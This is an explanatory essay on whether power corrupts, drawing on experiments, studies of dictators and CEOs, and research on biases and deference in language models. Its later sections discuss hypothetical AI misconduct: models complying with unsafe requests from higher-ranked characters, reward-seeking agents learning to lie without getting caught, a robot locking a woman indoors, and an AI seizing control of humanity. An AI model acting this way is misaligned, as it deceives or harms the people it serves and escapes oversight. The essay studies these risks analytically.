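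This support is for the direction of the effects and doesn't imply that they are large. A single study with 269,534 people could easily detect a correlation of 0.01, which would make almost no difference to how anyone behaves. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey sums up power as "like caffeine", in that it enhances what would normally be there. The article links power to helping and speaking up, and also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Guinote (2017), a review of research on people and animals, similarly describes power as an intensifier.

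If power intensifies people's existing tendencies, it can increase the differences between people without making the average person better or worse. Suppose half of a group would give away $10 and the other half would take $10. If power doubles what everyone does, the average stays at zero, but the people who are taken from lose twice as much. An experiment that compared only the averages would show no effect of power.

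### Imagined power and real power

Many experiments on power don't give participants any power. A common method is to ask one group to write about a time they had power over someone, and another group to write about a time someone had power over them. Bendahan and colleagues criticise this method because participants can guess what the experimenter is looking for, and because remembering power is not the same as having it. Since it is a popular belief that power corrupts, participants may guess that the experimenter expects this and act accordingly, which could exaggerate the effect.

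Some findings of this kind have shrunk when researchers repeated the experiments. Two early experiments suggested that merely thinking about power made people better at golf and darts, with a combined Cohen's d of 0.71. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* reported four new experiments with a combined estimate of 0.09, which was not statistically different from zero. Skill at golf and darts has little bearing on how dictators behave, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on a few small experiments.

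One finding closer to the abuse of power also weakened in later experiments. *When those who know do share* describes three experiments on whether power makes people withhold useful information from their group. In the first, people who had power and were concentrating on the task shared 0.80 pieces of important private information on average, compared with 1.71 for those with little power. The gap narrowed in the second experiment (1.15 against 1.62) and again in the third (1.37 against 1.71). Expressed as a correlation, the effect fell from 0.24 to 0.14 and then to 0.09.

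Power doesn't always make people overrate themselves, either. People tend to think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* found that power made no difference to this illusion, although the experimenters had manipulated power very strongly. Power may have made the illusion worse in narcissistic people, but this effect appeared in only one of two tests.

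These failures don't undermine the studies that used real money, which didn't ask anyone to remember or imagine power. But they mean that a long list of published effects isn't strong evidence just because it is long.

### When power makes people help

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results on how a temporary sense of power affects helping, giving and cooperating, and found no clear average effect. A decrease would be expected if power simply made people selfish. The estimate was −0.08 standard deviations both when researchers observed behaviour directly and when people reported their own, with zero well within the margin of error in each case. Of the 106 results, 66 came from methods that evoke an experience of power, such as the writing exercise, and 29 came from giving people a more or less powerful position. The averages for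 these two types of experiment were also close to zero and did not differ significantly from each other.

There is some evidence that the average is near zero because power increases helping in some cases and reduces it in others, not because power rarely matters. In ten results where other people could see the behaviour, power increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations. In thirteen where nobody could see it, power reduced helping by 0.37, although this estimate by itself just missed statistical significance. Power also increased helping when the request stressed the benefits to the helper, but not when it stressed the benefits to others.

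If this pattern is real, it matters a great deal for safety, which depends partly on what an agent does when it could go unpunished. Observers would see powerful people at their most generous and miss their worst behavior. But the evidence is thin. All 23 results came from samples that Zhu and colleagues class as Eastern. Two of the ten visible results have the same sample sizes and proportions of women as two others, so the same experiments may have been counted twice. Some entries also can't be right as printed, such as an effect of −0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.14.

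Research on social class also does not show that people at the top are generally less kind. A meta-analysis by Junhui Wu and colleagues, described in Kara-Yakoubian (2025), *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, covers 471 studies in 60 societies, with more than 2.3 million participants. People of higher class were slightly more generous and cooperative, with a correlation of 0.065. Bendahan and colleagues cite a much smaller set of studies, by Piff and colleagues from 2012, as evidence that higher status makes people behave more unethically.

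This difference is tiny. If we split people into two halves by class, about 52% of the higher half would be more generous than the typical person, compared with about 48% of the lower half. The correlation was 0.065 in public but only 0.016 in private, a weaker version of the pattern for power. The correlation was also somewhat larger when helping required people to give something up than when they only stated their intentions.

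Wu's results make it hard to argue that a high position generally makes people antisocial. They don't directly contradict Piff's, because someone can give generously to charity and still cheat at cards. Neither body of work is strong evidence about power itself, since a poorly paid prison guard can have more power over other people than a rich retired dentist. Most of the studies of class are also correlational, so they can't show that class causes either generosity or dishonesty.

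Culture may affect how people use power. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies of corrupt attitudes, abuse of discretion and bribe-taking with 447 people, including samples from Britain and China. Among people with an individualistic outlook, those with power were more corrupt than those without it, but the reverse was true among people with a collectivistic outlook, who put more emphasis on their group. Perhaps the collectivists saw power more as a duty than as an opportunity.

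Zhu and colleagues found no such difference for helping. Their average was −0.13 in Eastern samples and 0.02 in Western ones, a gap well within the margin of error. Both findings can be true, since refusing a bribe is different from helping a stranger, and a person's outlook can differ from their country's. But 447 people across four studies are too few to conclude that power makes officials honest in one half of the world and dishonest in the other.

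### How much a clean record is worth

This evidence supports the view that power loosens restraint, and that what people then do depends on who they are and on the situation. It counts against the stronger claim that power makes everyone worse. The experiments with real money best support the finding that power loosens restraint. The evidence about which people and situations turn out badly is much patchier, so it is hard to predict how powerful people will act.

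In one respect, power made the Swiss leaders easier to predict. When they had one follower and three options, always betting on the more common type of choice would have been right about 61% of the time. When they had three followers and four options, always betting on harm would have been right about 78% of the time. But the same bet would have been right only 47% of the time for the students tested by Giurge and colleagues, who faced almost the same options. Since the prediction failed at a second university, we should not be very confident that it would hold in a government.

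Watching how people behave before they have power isn't a reliable solution. In the second Swiss study, 47% of leaders with little power made no harmful choices in the last two stages, compared with only 19% of those with more power. Chance decided who got more power, so the groups are comparable. This implies that well over half of the leaders who behaved well with little power would have chosen harm at least once with more, though the groups were too small to give an exact proportion. An employer who promoted only people with clean records would still have promoted many who would go on to take from their followers.

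Human limits on memory and computation gave the followers little protection, because a leader only had to read three or four lines on a sheet of paper and pick the one with the largest number.

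## Powerful people outside the laboratory, and what restrains them

The student leaders in Switzerland could take about ten dollars from a follower and lost their power when the session ended, whereas a dictator may command an army for thirty years. The historian Lord Acton wrote that "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely", and the next line of his letter is "Great men are almost always bad men" (Econlib, 2013). The first line is about how power changes people, but the second could be true even if power didn't change them and bad men were simply better at becoming great.

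In *Does power corrupt?*, the essayist acotra gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. In acotra's view, power changed him very little, because he had the same double-or-nothing attitude to risk before and after he made his billions.

Researchers can't randomly assign rulers to countries, so economists have used rulers' unexpected deaths to find out how much difference one ruler makes.

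### Rulers who died by chance

Comparing a country before and after a change of ruler can easily mislead. A president may lose an election because of a recession, and the economy would probably recover whoever took over, so the new president looks better than the old one even if they governed no better. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying only rulers who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with recent economic growth.

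They gathered records of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 57 such deaths with usable growth data. For each death, they compared average yearly growth in income per person over the five years before with that over the five years after.

Growth varies for many reasons, so any two five-year periods will differ somewhat. Jones and Olken therefore ask whether the differences around a death are larger than usual for that country. Their measure is

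$$J=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{(\text{after}_i-\text{before}_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2/T}$$

where $Z$ is the number of deaths, $T$ is the number of years in each average (here five), and $\sigma_i^2$ is the usual variance of yearly growth in country $i$. The bottom of the fraction is the squared difference that ordinary ups and downs would produce on average, so $J$ should be close to 1 if rulers make no difference. In a country where yearly growth has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, two five-year averages typically differ by about 3.8 points through luck alone. A single dramatic recovery therefore proves little.

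| Rulers who died | Number | $J$ | Chance of a $J$ this high if rulers made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 6% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% |
| Democratic leaders | 22 | 1.00 | 46% |

A second test, which relies on fewer assumptions about growth, gave stronger evidence for the whole group. When Jones and Olken repeated the comparison on periods that ended five years earlier, before anybody had died, they found nothing unusual for the whole group.

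The effect came from autocracies, especially those with the fewest checks. It was very clear among nine autocrats whose countries had no political parties, but undetectable among fifteen whose countries had them. Jones and Olken estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds 2.1 percentage points to annual growth, which would leave a country about 23% richer after ten years than an average one would.

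Average growth barely changed after the deaths (−0.1 percentage points), because some successors did much better and others much worse. China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. But Jones and Olken point out that the democratic institutions that might have stopped Machel could also have held back Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, notes that their method shows that leaders matter in general, but not how much any particular leader contributed. Mao's successors, for example, may have had better luck as well as better policies.

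This result fits the idea that power intensifies what people are already like. When checks are weak, millions depend on one person's judgement, which may be good or bad. That is still bad for safety, because a country can't easily undo a disaster, even if a boom was equally likely.

Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt can be tested further. If power corrupted rulers steadily, the longest-serving ones should be the worst, and growth should improve most after they die. Jones and Olken found that time in office did not predict the change in growth. This is only weak evidence against Acton, because a ruler can steal, torture and murder while the economy does well. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after rulers died, but wars are rare enough that a study of 57 deaths could miss an effect.

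Studying rulers who died by chance in office removes one kind of selection but leaves others. Autocracies without parties differ from democracies in many ways besides the ruler's freedom of action. An autocrat who dies of heart disease in office has survived every attempted coup, so the sample leaves out rulers whose own officers removed them, and those rulers may well have included some of the worst.

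### Dictators and war

Political scientists who compare dictatorships call a regime personalist when one person controls the important appointments and the security forces. As a result, no party or group of officers can reliably remove that person. In other dictatorships, a party committee or a military junta can remove the ruler.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), tests whether restraints on dictators affect how often they start international conflicts. Weeks argues that insiders in some regimes hold the leader to account, contrary to the conventional view that dictators answer to nobody. She argues that the insiders' attitudes matter too, since civilian officials are more sceptical of force than military officers are. Personalist rulers have no insiders who can hold them to account. *Checks and Balances*, a textbook chapter that uses Weeks's data,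 summarises the result as showing that some autocracies restrain their leaders as well as democracies do.

If so, a dozen colleagues with the power to dismiss a ruler may be enough to prevent a reckless war even without elections, though they may do nothing for the ruler's own subjects.

Rulers also differ in what happens to them after a mistake. Weeks finds in *Dictators at War and Peace* that some authoritarian leaders are punished at home for failures abroad, while others survive all but the most serious defeats. Argentina's junta forced out its leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982. Saddam Hussein lost the war over Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another twelve years. A ruler who expects to survive defeat has less reason to check carefully whether a war is winnable.

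Selection is a serious difficulty here, because countries do not get personalist rulers by chance. People who win power by violence may already be unusually willing to use it, and so dangerous under any constitution. Hostile neighbours can also make a country more likely both to fight and to accept military rule. Military rule would then be associated with war even if it had no effect on whether countries fight. Comparisons between regimes are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of restraint than Jones and Olken's comparison within countries.

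### Overconfident chief executives

Chief executives have less power than dictators, but they raise the same question of whether the office makes people overconfident or overconfident people get the office. Studying this requires a measure of overconfidence that doesn't depend on how the company later performs. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, used chief executives' personal investments, classing them as overconfident if they kept options on their company's shares long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. These executives made more takeovers than others did, and investors reacted worse to their takeover announcements.

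An executive might hold on to options for other reasons, such as private knowledge that the company is doing well. A board that wants the company to expand may also choose a bold chief executive, and the takeovers would then reflect the board's wishes as much as the executive's bias.

Promotion can fill the top jobs with overconfident people even if holding those jobs makes nobody more overconfident. Imagine 1,000 managers, of whom 100 are overconfident and each bet heavily on a risky project. One in five of these bets succeeds spectacularly. The other 900 managers are careful, and only one in fifty has a spectacular success. If the board considers only spectacular successes, it will have 20 overconfident candidates and 18 careful ones. Overconfident people are 10% of the managers but 53% of the candidates. The 80 whose bets failed have left, so the board is not reminded how often such bets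 fail.

Jones and Olken also mention work on how share prices react when an executive dies unexpectedly. The reaction can show how much investors thought the executive mattered, but not that overconfidence was the reason. Executives also face more external limits than personalist rulers do, since shareholders can replace them, banks can refuse them loans, and customers can go elsewhere.

### How mistakes survive at the top

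An ordinary bias does more damage in a powerful person because fewer people correct it and its consequences harm more people. This can happen even if powerful people are no stupider or more biased than anyone else.

No ruler can inspect all of a country's farms, so rulers have to rely on reports. In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials under pressure to meet impossible targets reported huge grain harvests that did not exist. The state took its share based on those figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy, Mao dismissed him, and other officials could see that they too might lose their posts if they were honest.

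Fear also changes what a ruler can learn from silence. Take a ruler with five advisers, who thinks that a plan has a 30% chance of failing. The advisers complain only about plans that really are failing, and each decides independently whether to speak. If the plan is failing and each adviser would say so with probability 0.6, silence from all five is very reassuring, because it cuts the chance of failure to about 0.4%. Now suppose the advisers are frightened, and each would speak up with probability only 0.05. After silence from all five, the chance of failure is

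$$\frac{0.3\times0.95^5}{0.3\times0.95^5+0.7}\approx 0.25$$

The ruler has learned almost nothing from the advisers' silence. A ruler who mistakes the frightened advisers for frank ones will feel nearly certain of a plan that has one chance in four of failing. Here, limited attention makes power more dangerous, because a ruler who could see the fields directly would not need the advisers.

*[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a LessWrong discussion page, describes a similar process, in which rulers have random ideas and believe they are doing good because their yes-men agree. It recommends an official opposition, whose members have a reason to point out mistakes.

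Central control also removes the variety that normally limits the damage from an error. If a million farmers each have a one in ten chance of sowing at the wrong time, and they judge independently, about a tenth of the crop fails every year. If one equally competent ruler sets the date for everybody, the average loss over many years is the same, but the whole crop fails about one year in ten. This is more dangerous because people can get by on nine-tenths of a harvest but not without any harvest at all.

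### Decency between people of similar strength

According to a forum comment on Issawiki, friendliness is largely a tool for cooperating with equals. This is more pessimistic than the view that powerful people mostly mean well and merely lack good information, because it implies that decency itself depends on the balance of power. If the comment is right, an AI that faithfully imitated typical human friendliness would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it and it never improved itself.

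Great power is also unfamiliar to almost everyone, as an office is to a robot trained in a factory. People learn manners among siblings, classmates and neighbours who can answer back, so they get no practice at treating others well when nobody can object.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2008 for why people abuse power once they gain it. An ancestor who used power to take more food and more mates would have left more children. But a would-be chief who openly promised to do this would have won few supporters, and people are not good enough liars to hide such a plan reliably. Evolution could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believe that the present rulers are corrupt and that they would do better, but who enjoy power once they have it. On this account, young rebels do not plan their later abuse of power. The LessWrong page summarising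 Yudkowsky's essay adds that people can overcome these tendencies.

This would explain why a candidate's sincerity is such a poor guarantee of good conduct in power. But it is easy to invent an evolutionary story for a familiar pattern, and this one has some problems. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to restrain anyone who tries to dominate them, so it is unclear how many of our ancestors had much power to abuse. The explanation also predicts that rulers will enrich themselves and favour their families. Many do, but Stalin had several of his in-laws shot. The yes-men explanation fits such cases better, since it allows a ruler's ideas to change in any direction.

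The two explanations would have different consequences for an AI. A machine would not have the appetite for power that evolved in humans unless its makers copied it, perhaps by accident. But an agent of any design could go wrong through bad feedback if everyone who reported to it depended on its favour.

Some rulers do give up power. In Jones and Olken's data, 131 of 1,184 departures from office were voluntary retirements, and another 178 followed term limits. But a ruler may retire to avoid a coup, and a president who leaves when the constitution requires it may have had no way to stay. George Washington is a better example, because he gave up command of a victorious army in 1783, when nobody could easily have forced him to. Yet his willingness to give up power over fellow landowners did not extend to the more than a hundred people he held in slavery until he died, who had no means of resisting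 him.

Private life provides more evidence that people can be kind without any threat of retaliation. A baby can't punish its parents, yet most parents look after their babies devotedly. Evolution explains this easily, because the baby carries their genes. It doesn't so easily explain why many hired carers are gentle with dementia patients who will remember nothing and have no visitors, though some carers are cruel. People also treat animals inconsistently. The same family may pay a vet to save its dog and buy the cheapest chicken without asking how the bird lived.

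These examples rule out the claim that friendliness is only a tool, but not the forum comment's weaker claim that it is largely a tool and often fails. The weaker claim is consistent with there being many kind carers and a few leaders like Washington. Nobody knows how often friendliness fails, but even a modest failure rate would be alarming in an agent with enormous power.

### Which restraints depend on a balance of power

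Human societies use several restraints at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. The AI researchers Baldi and Segerie observe that human intelligence is not safe, given its record of wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. They attribute humanity's survival to layers of defence that begin before birth and continue through adult life. The following table lists their layers and adds two final columns, which show where each layer operates and whether it would still work on someone nobody else could overpower.

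| Layer | What it consists of | Where it operates | Would it still work on someone nobody could overpower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Empathy and reluctance to hurt others | Inside the person | Possibly |
| Upbringing | Examples, rewards and punishments in childhood | Outside at first, then inside | Possibly, if it took hold early |
| Principles | A few explicit rules, such as the Ten Commandments | Inside, once learned | Possibly |
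| Social monitoring | People watching one another and demanding reasons | Outside | Hardly |
| Law | Detailed rules for particular activities | Outside | No |
| Enforcement | Police, prisons and armies | Outside | No |

Enforcement most obviously depends on a balance of power, since the police can't arrest a person who commands them. Law depends on enforcement, at least for people who don't want to obey it. Social monitoring can work without force because most people dislike disapproval, but others must be able to find out what someone did and say so. A ruler who controls the newspapers and jails critics removes most of that restraint without changing any law.

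The inner layers are more durable, but a balance of power helps to form and maintain them. Parents can teach a four-year-old not to hit partly because they are stronger than the child. Principles learned this way may last a lifetime, but people still have to apply them to particular cases, and can use motivated reasoning to find an exception when one is convenient. A friend who says "that's just an excuse" makes this harder, but powerful people often have fewer friends who will say it.

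Empathy, a good upbringing and a police force restrain people by affecting what they want or what they can get away with. None of the six layers is a limit on memory, speed or computation, though such limits may help the outer layers work, since a thief who can't foresee every clue is easier to catch.

Even the most powerful humans have always faced external limits. A dictator has to sleep, and needs soldiers, clerks and tax collectors who could refuse to obey. This dependence may explain why Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for autocrats who ruled alongside political parties. It also means that everyone else together could have stopped any person in history, so even the worst tyrants don't show how a human mind would behave if no one could stop it.

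Baldi and Segerie acknowledge that neither nature nor upbringing has made human intelligence fully safe, and suggest that perhaps neither should, because people sometimes need to fight an aggressor. The outer layers rely on people's ability to fight. If an agent were too strong to fight, people would have to rely on whatever empathy and principles it had. Baldi and Segerie consider how to give an AI empathy an open problem.

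## What an AI takes over when it copies humans

An engineer who wanted a machine with human empathy and principles could try to copy them from people in three ways: imitate what people do, build a machine that learns the way a brain learns, or simulate one particular brain. Each method would carry over different traits.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, so it learns to copy what people tend to write in all kinds of situations. It can produce a kind letter or a biased estimate without going through the mental process that would lead a person to write one.

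Copying the brain's design means building a learner with similar learning rules and letting it learn for itself. Such a machine would learn as people do but might not want what people want. Humans care about their reputations and rats don't, for example, though the two species share much of the machinery of reward learning.

A whole-brain emulation would be a simulation detailed enough to reproduce one person, including their memories, sympathies and grudges. Nobody has made one of a human. An emulation would copy more of a person than other kinds of AI do, so research on people applies to it most directly. If an emulated person gained control over others, the Swiss experiments with student leaders would be relevant evidence, and a spotless record beforehand would be weak reassurance that they would use that control well.

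| What engineers copy | What should come with it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Knowledge, habits and manners that show up in the record | Things people do but seldom write down |
| The brain's design | Ways of perceiving, learning and planning | Particular goals and social instincts |
| A whole brain | One person's abilities, values and flaws | The neighbours, laws and short life that restrained that person |

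Only imitation is in wide use, so it is the only one of the three that researchers can test on a large scale.

### Which biases come across

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pretraining) and then on examples of instructions and good answers (finetuning). A human-like bias could come from either stage.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or finetuning has more influence on a model's biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They trained every combination three times with different random settings and tested the results for 32 biases. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one with a trigger. In an anchoring test, for example, the model has to choose what percentage to allocate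 to some purpose, and the trigger version first asks whether it will be more than 74%.

The biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instructions. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a bias in the same direction as humans', the original finetuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the original finetuned T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most models built on OLMo still scored below zero and most built on T5 still scored above it. Itzhak and colleagues found the same overall pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had finetuned.

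Models built from the same pretrained model share biases only loosely. On a measure of how well models fall into groups with similar biases, where 1 would mean perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. Some biases also changed a lot when only the random settings differed.

This experiment can't show that the biases came from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces biases to human text, to the architecture, and to training on ratings from people who are themselves biased. An architecture that processes words in sequence, for example, can make a model sensitive to their order regardless of the text's content.

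The order of answer options does have a large effect. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice opinion questions, and the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how developers train models. A language model's bias can therefore resemble a human bias but have little to do with humans.

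Some human biases are even reversed in AI models. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four developers on thirty management decisions, five for each of six biases, and collected 12,350 answers. The score is how far the bias's trigger shifts the average answer, divided by the length of the answer scale. On a scale with eleven options, which is ten steps long, a score of 0.16 means a shift of 1.6 steps.

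| Bias | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.34 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | −0.59 | Opposite in all seven, but very uneven across questions |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.14 | Opposite in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
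| Escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan) | −0.07 | Opposite in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.04 | No clear effect |

Each bias was tested with only five questions, so the reversal is firmly established only for framing. Kraishan also notes that an earlier study, which put a much larger set of these questions to older models, found mostly human-like biases. Heavy training to give rational-sounding answers may have caused the reversals by pushing the models past neutral, but this is a guess. The result for loss aversion might not be an error, since someone maximising the average payoff would make similar choices.

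The reversed framing effect is still a framing effect, because the model's choice depends on the wording. A company that tested a model only for the human direction of the effect might wrongly conclude that wording made no difference.

Kraishan also tested whether models become less biased when they reason longer before answering. Models designed to reason were no less biased than similar models that answer directly. One Claude model's average reasoning rose from zero to about 620 tokens (words or parts of words), but its biases stayed about the same size. Tests of the other models were less informative because GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every reasoning limit above zero, and two others did not follow the limit.

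According to the resource-rational account of anchoring, people stop adjusting because further thought takes effort. A model with plenty of room to think should then anchor less, but these models did not. They may have learned to give anchored answers from human text, and so copied the result of a human trade-off between accuracy and effort without facing the same trade-off. Telling the models to restate every number in the question reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by 0.015, which could be chance.

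People rarely ask a chatbot a question without any earlier messages. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight older models on 24,300 combinations of decisions and user messages. Each model answered with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed one of nine human biases, such as overoptimism about a plan. The average size of the biases in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.35 with no earlier message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one.

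A biased message increased bias in six of the eight models compared with no message, but most of the increase came from adding any message, biased or not. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, a neutral message reduced bias from 0.39 to 0.29. Users didn't pass on their particular biases. A user who showed anchoring made a model no more prone to anchoring than a user with a different bias did. The measure ignores the direction of a bias, so these figures don't show whether the models became more or less like people.

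The planning fallacy was the only bias that grew in all eight models. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hoped this bias would make a machine mishandle a takeover, but it would be an unreliable safeguard because its strength depends on whether somebody has just spoken to the machine.

### Sharing money and deferring to rank

If language models copied how people behave when they have power, they should be somewhat greedy. Economists test this in people with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. On average, people give away about 28%. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models play the dictator, with ten wordings of the instructions and ten repetitions of each. Most models typically split the money equally. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, and only a small Qwen model noticeably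 tended to keep more than half.

The models' generosity depended heavily on details. Einwiller and colleagues found that several became more generous when given the standing instructions that DeepSeek gives its own chatbot. Gemini gave away much more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. It also tended to become more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous.

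The money was imaginary and the models had no use for it, which weakens the comparison with people. It might be fairer to compare the models' choices with what people say they would do. Hardly any of the Swiss students recommended the harmful option before the game, but most of the leaders who gained power chose it at least once. Human text contains much more advice to share fairly than honest accounts of what people took when nobody was looking, so a model that learned from it could easily pick up people's ideals better than their behaviour.

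That would be good news if the model also acted on those ideals when it had something to gain, but an experiment with imaginary money can't show whether it would.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models act out conversations between people of unequal rank, such as a head chef and a sous chef or a judge and a lawyer. Higher-ranking characters were more persuasive. With Qwen 2.5 7B, they persuaded the other character in 30.9% of conversations, compared with 25.0% for lower-ranking characters. With GPT-5, the figures were 18.2% and 15.7%.

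Rank also affected whether a character went along with an unsafe request. In the GPT-5 conversations, 7.4% of requests from higher-ranked characters succeeded, compared with 5.2% from lower-ranked ones. In the Qwen 2.5 7B conversations, the figures were 11.5% and 8.1%, but the paper elsewhere gives them as 7.3% and 5.5%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The gap was generally smaller in larger models. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke.

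Vijjini and colleagues then described the effect to the models and told them not to show it. Unsafe compliance in GPT-5 fell to 0.3% or less for both ranks, but Qwen 2.5 7B still complied with 8.2% of unsafe requests from people of higher rank and 6.0% of those from people of lower rank. So developers can remove this kind of deference from some models with an instruction.

These conversations tested whether models defer to power. The higher-ranking character had no chance to enrich itself, so the results don't show whether models copy the corruption that power can bring. Deference is itself dangerous, because an assistant that is more willing to help with something harmful when a boss asks lets a bad boss do more harm.

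Human flaws have therefore carried over to these models unevenly. The models anchored like people, reacted to framing in the opposite way, deferred somewhat to rank, and shared imaginary money more generously than people share real money. Some models also rationalise answers that training has rewarded, much as people rationalise what they want to believe. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from knowledge of humans alone. The traits that make people tolerable to live with may carry over just as irregularly, so developers can't assume that a model that copies humans will be as safe as a human.

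### Why a brain-like machine might lack human decency

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that a machine that resembled the brain more closely could be much worse. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

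To run a company for years or found a new science, an AI would have to find the few actions that work among an astronomical number that don't. Byrnes thinks there are only two practical ways to find them. The AI can imitate skilled people, or it can pursue goals, meaning that it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that bring about the future it prefers.

An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates mostly aren't. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. By contrast, a goal-pursuing AI searches for whatever scores highest, and the search tends to turn harmless-sounding goals into alarming ones. An AI with the goal of making a person happy may score well by drugging them, and one penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

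On this account, the brain is a goal-pursuing system. People learn from reward and make plans, but they are mostly not ruthless because evolution also gave them social instincts. An engineer who copied the learning and planning but not the instincts would get a capable machine that lacked human decency. A machine with a very brain-like design could therefore behave less like a person than a language model does. Byrnes hopes that engineers will learn to build in such instincts, but thinks nobody yet knows how.

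One objection from readers of the essay was that two categories are too few. People also change their minds because something surprised them, which is neither imitation nor the ruthless pursuit of a goal. A defender replied that imitation and goal pursuit are the only methods anybody has got to work. That is fair as a description of current engineering, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

Another objection is that developers can combine imitation with reward-based training, as they already do with language models. A model might take its goals and manners from human text and then get better at pursuing those goals. Good scientists and entrepreneurs work towards distant outcomes for years without becoming ruthless. One reader suggested continuing to train the model's character while it learns, so that it interprets new experiences through the values it already has, as people often do. Byrnes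 doubts that the model's original decency would survive a long period of independent learning.

A third reader asked whether a model could learn how people make discoveries, including their social instincts, by imitating them. Byrnes replied that a model studying the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject nobody has invented yet. This prediction about language models could be wrong without affecting the warning about machines that copy the brain's design.

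One reader doubted that humans are good models to imitate, since most of history looks ruthless and even people who aren't sociopaths can be ruthless when they hold a lot of power. The evidence on dictators supports this. An AI that imitates humans would mostly learn how people behave among others of similar power, because most of the record describes that.

The best-supported part of the argument is that reward-seeking systems exploit gaps in their instructions. AI researchers saw this repeatedly long before today's language models. Byrnes extrapolates from this to a superintelligence that is ruthless in general, which is much less certain. But the first part is enough to show that copying the brain's learning rules does not automatically copy human kindness.

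### Reducing uncertainty by taking control

The theory that brains work by minimising uncertainty leads to the same gap. An agent can minimise uncertainty by making its surroundings more predictable, which may involve controlling other people.

Imagine a household robot that tries only to minimise its uncertainty about whether an elderly woman will go out each day. She goes out on half of all days. If the robot knows nothing more, its uncertainty is 1 bit a day, the same as for a coin toss. If it learns that she usually goes out when it is dry, and so predicts correctly 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to

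$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Locking the front door would reduce the robot's uncertainty to zero, so a robot whose only goal was prediction would choose that over any amount of understanding.

People don't usually treat their grandmothers this way, so on this theory something else must be guiding them. Kulveit attributes this to fixed priors set by evolution. A robot would need an equivalent, perhaps a fixed expectation that the woman comes and goes as she pleases. Minimising uncertainty would not produce it, so the engineers would have to specify it, and they would face much the same problem as with Byrnes's social instincts.

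### The case for imitation

Anyone who accepts Byrnes's worry about AIs that pursue goals might prefer to stick to AIs that imitate humans. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the strongest claim for imitators in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and better imitators are less likely to make such an obvious mistake.

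Most of the paper answers arguments that an imitator could be dangerous anyway. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that an AI may need a component that decides what to focus on if it is to predict people well. This component's goal is accurate prediction, and it could serve that goal best by seizing control of humanity and using all available resources for prediction.

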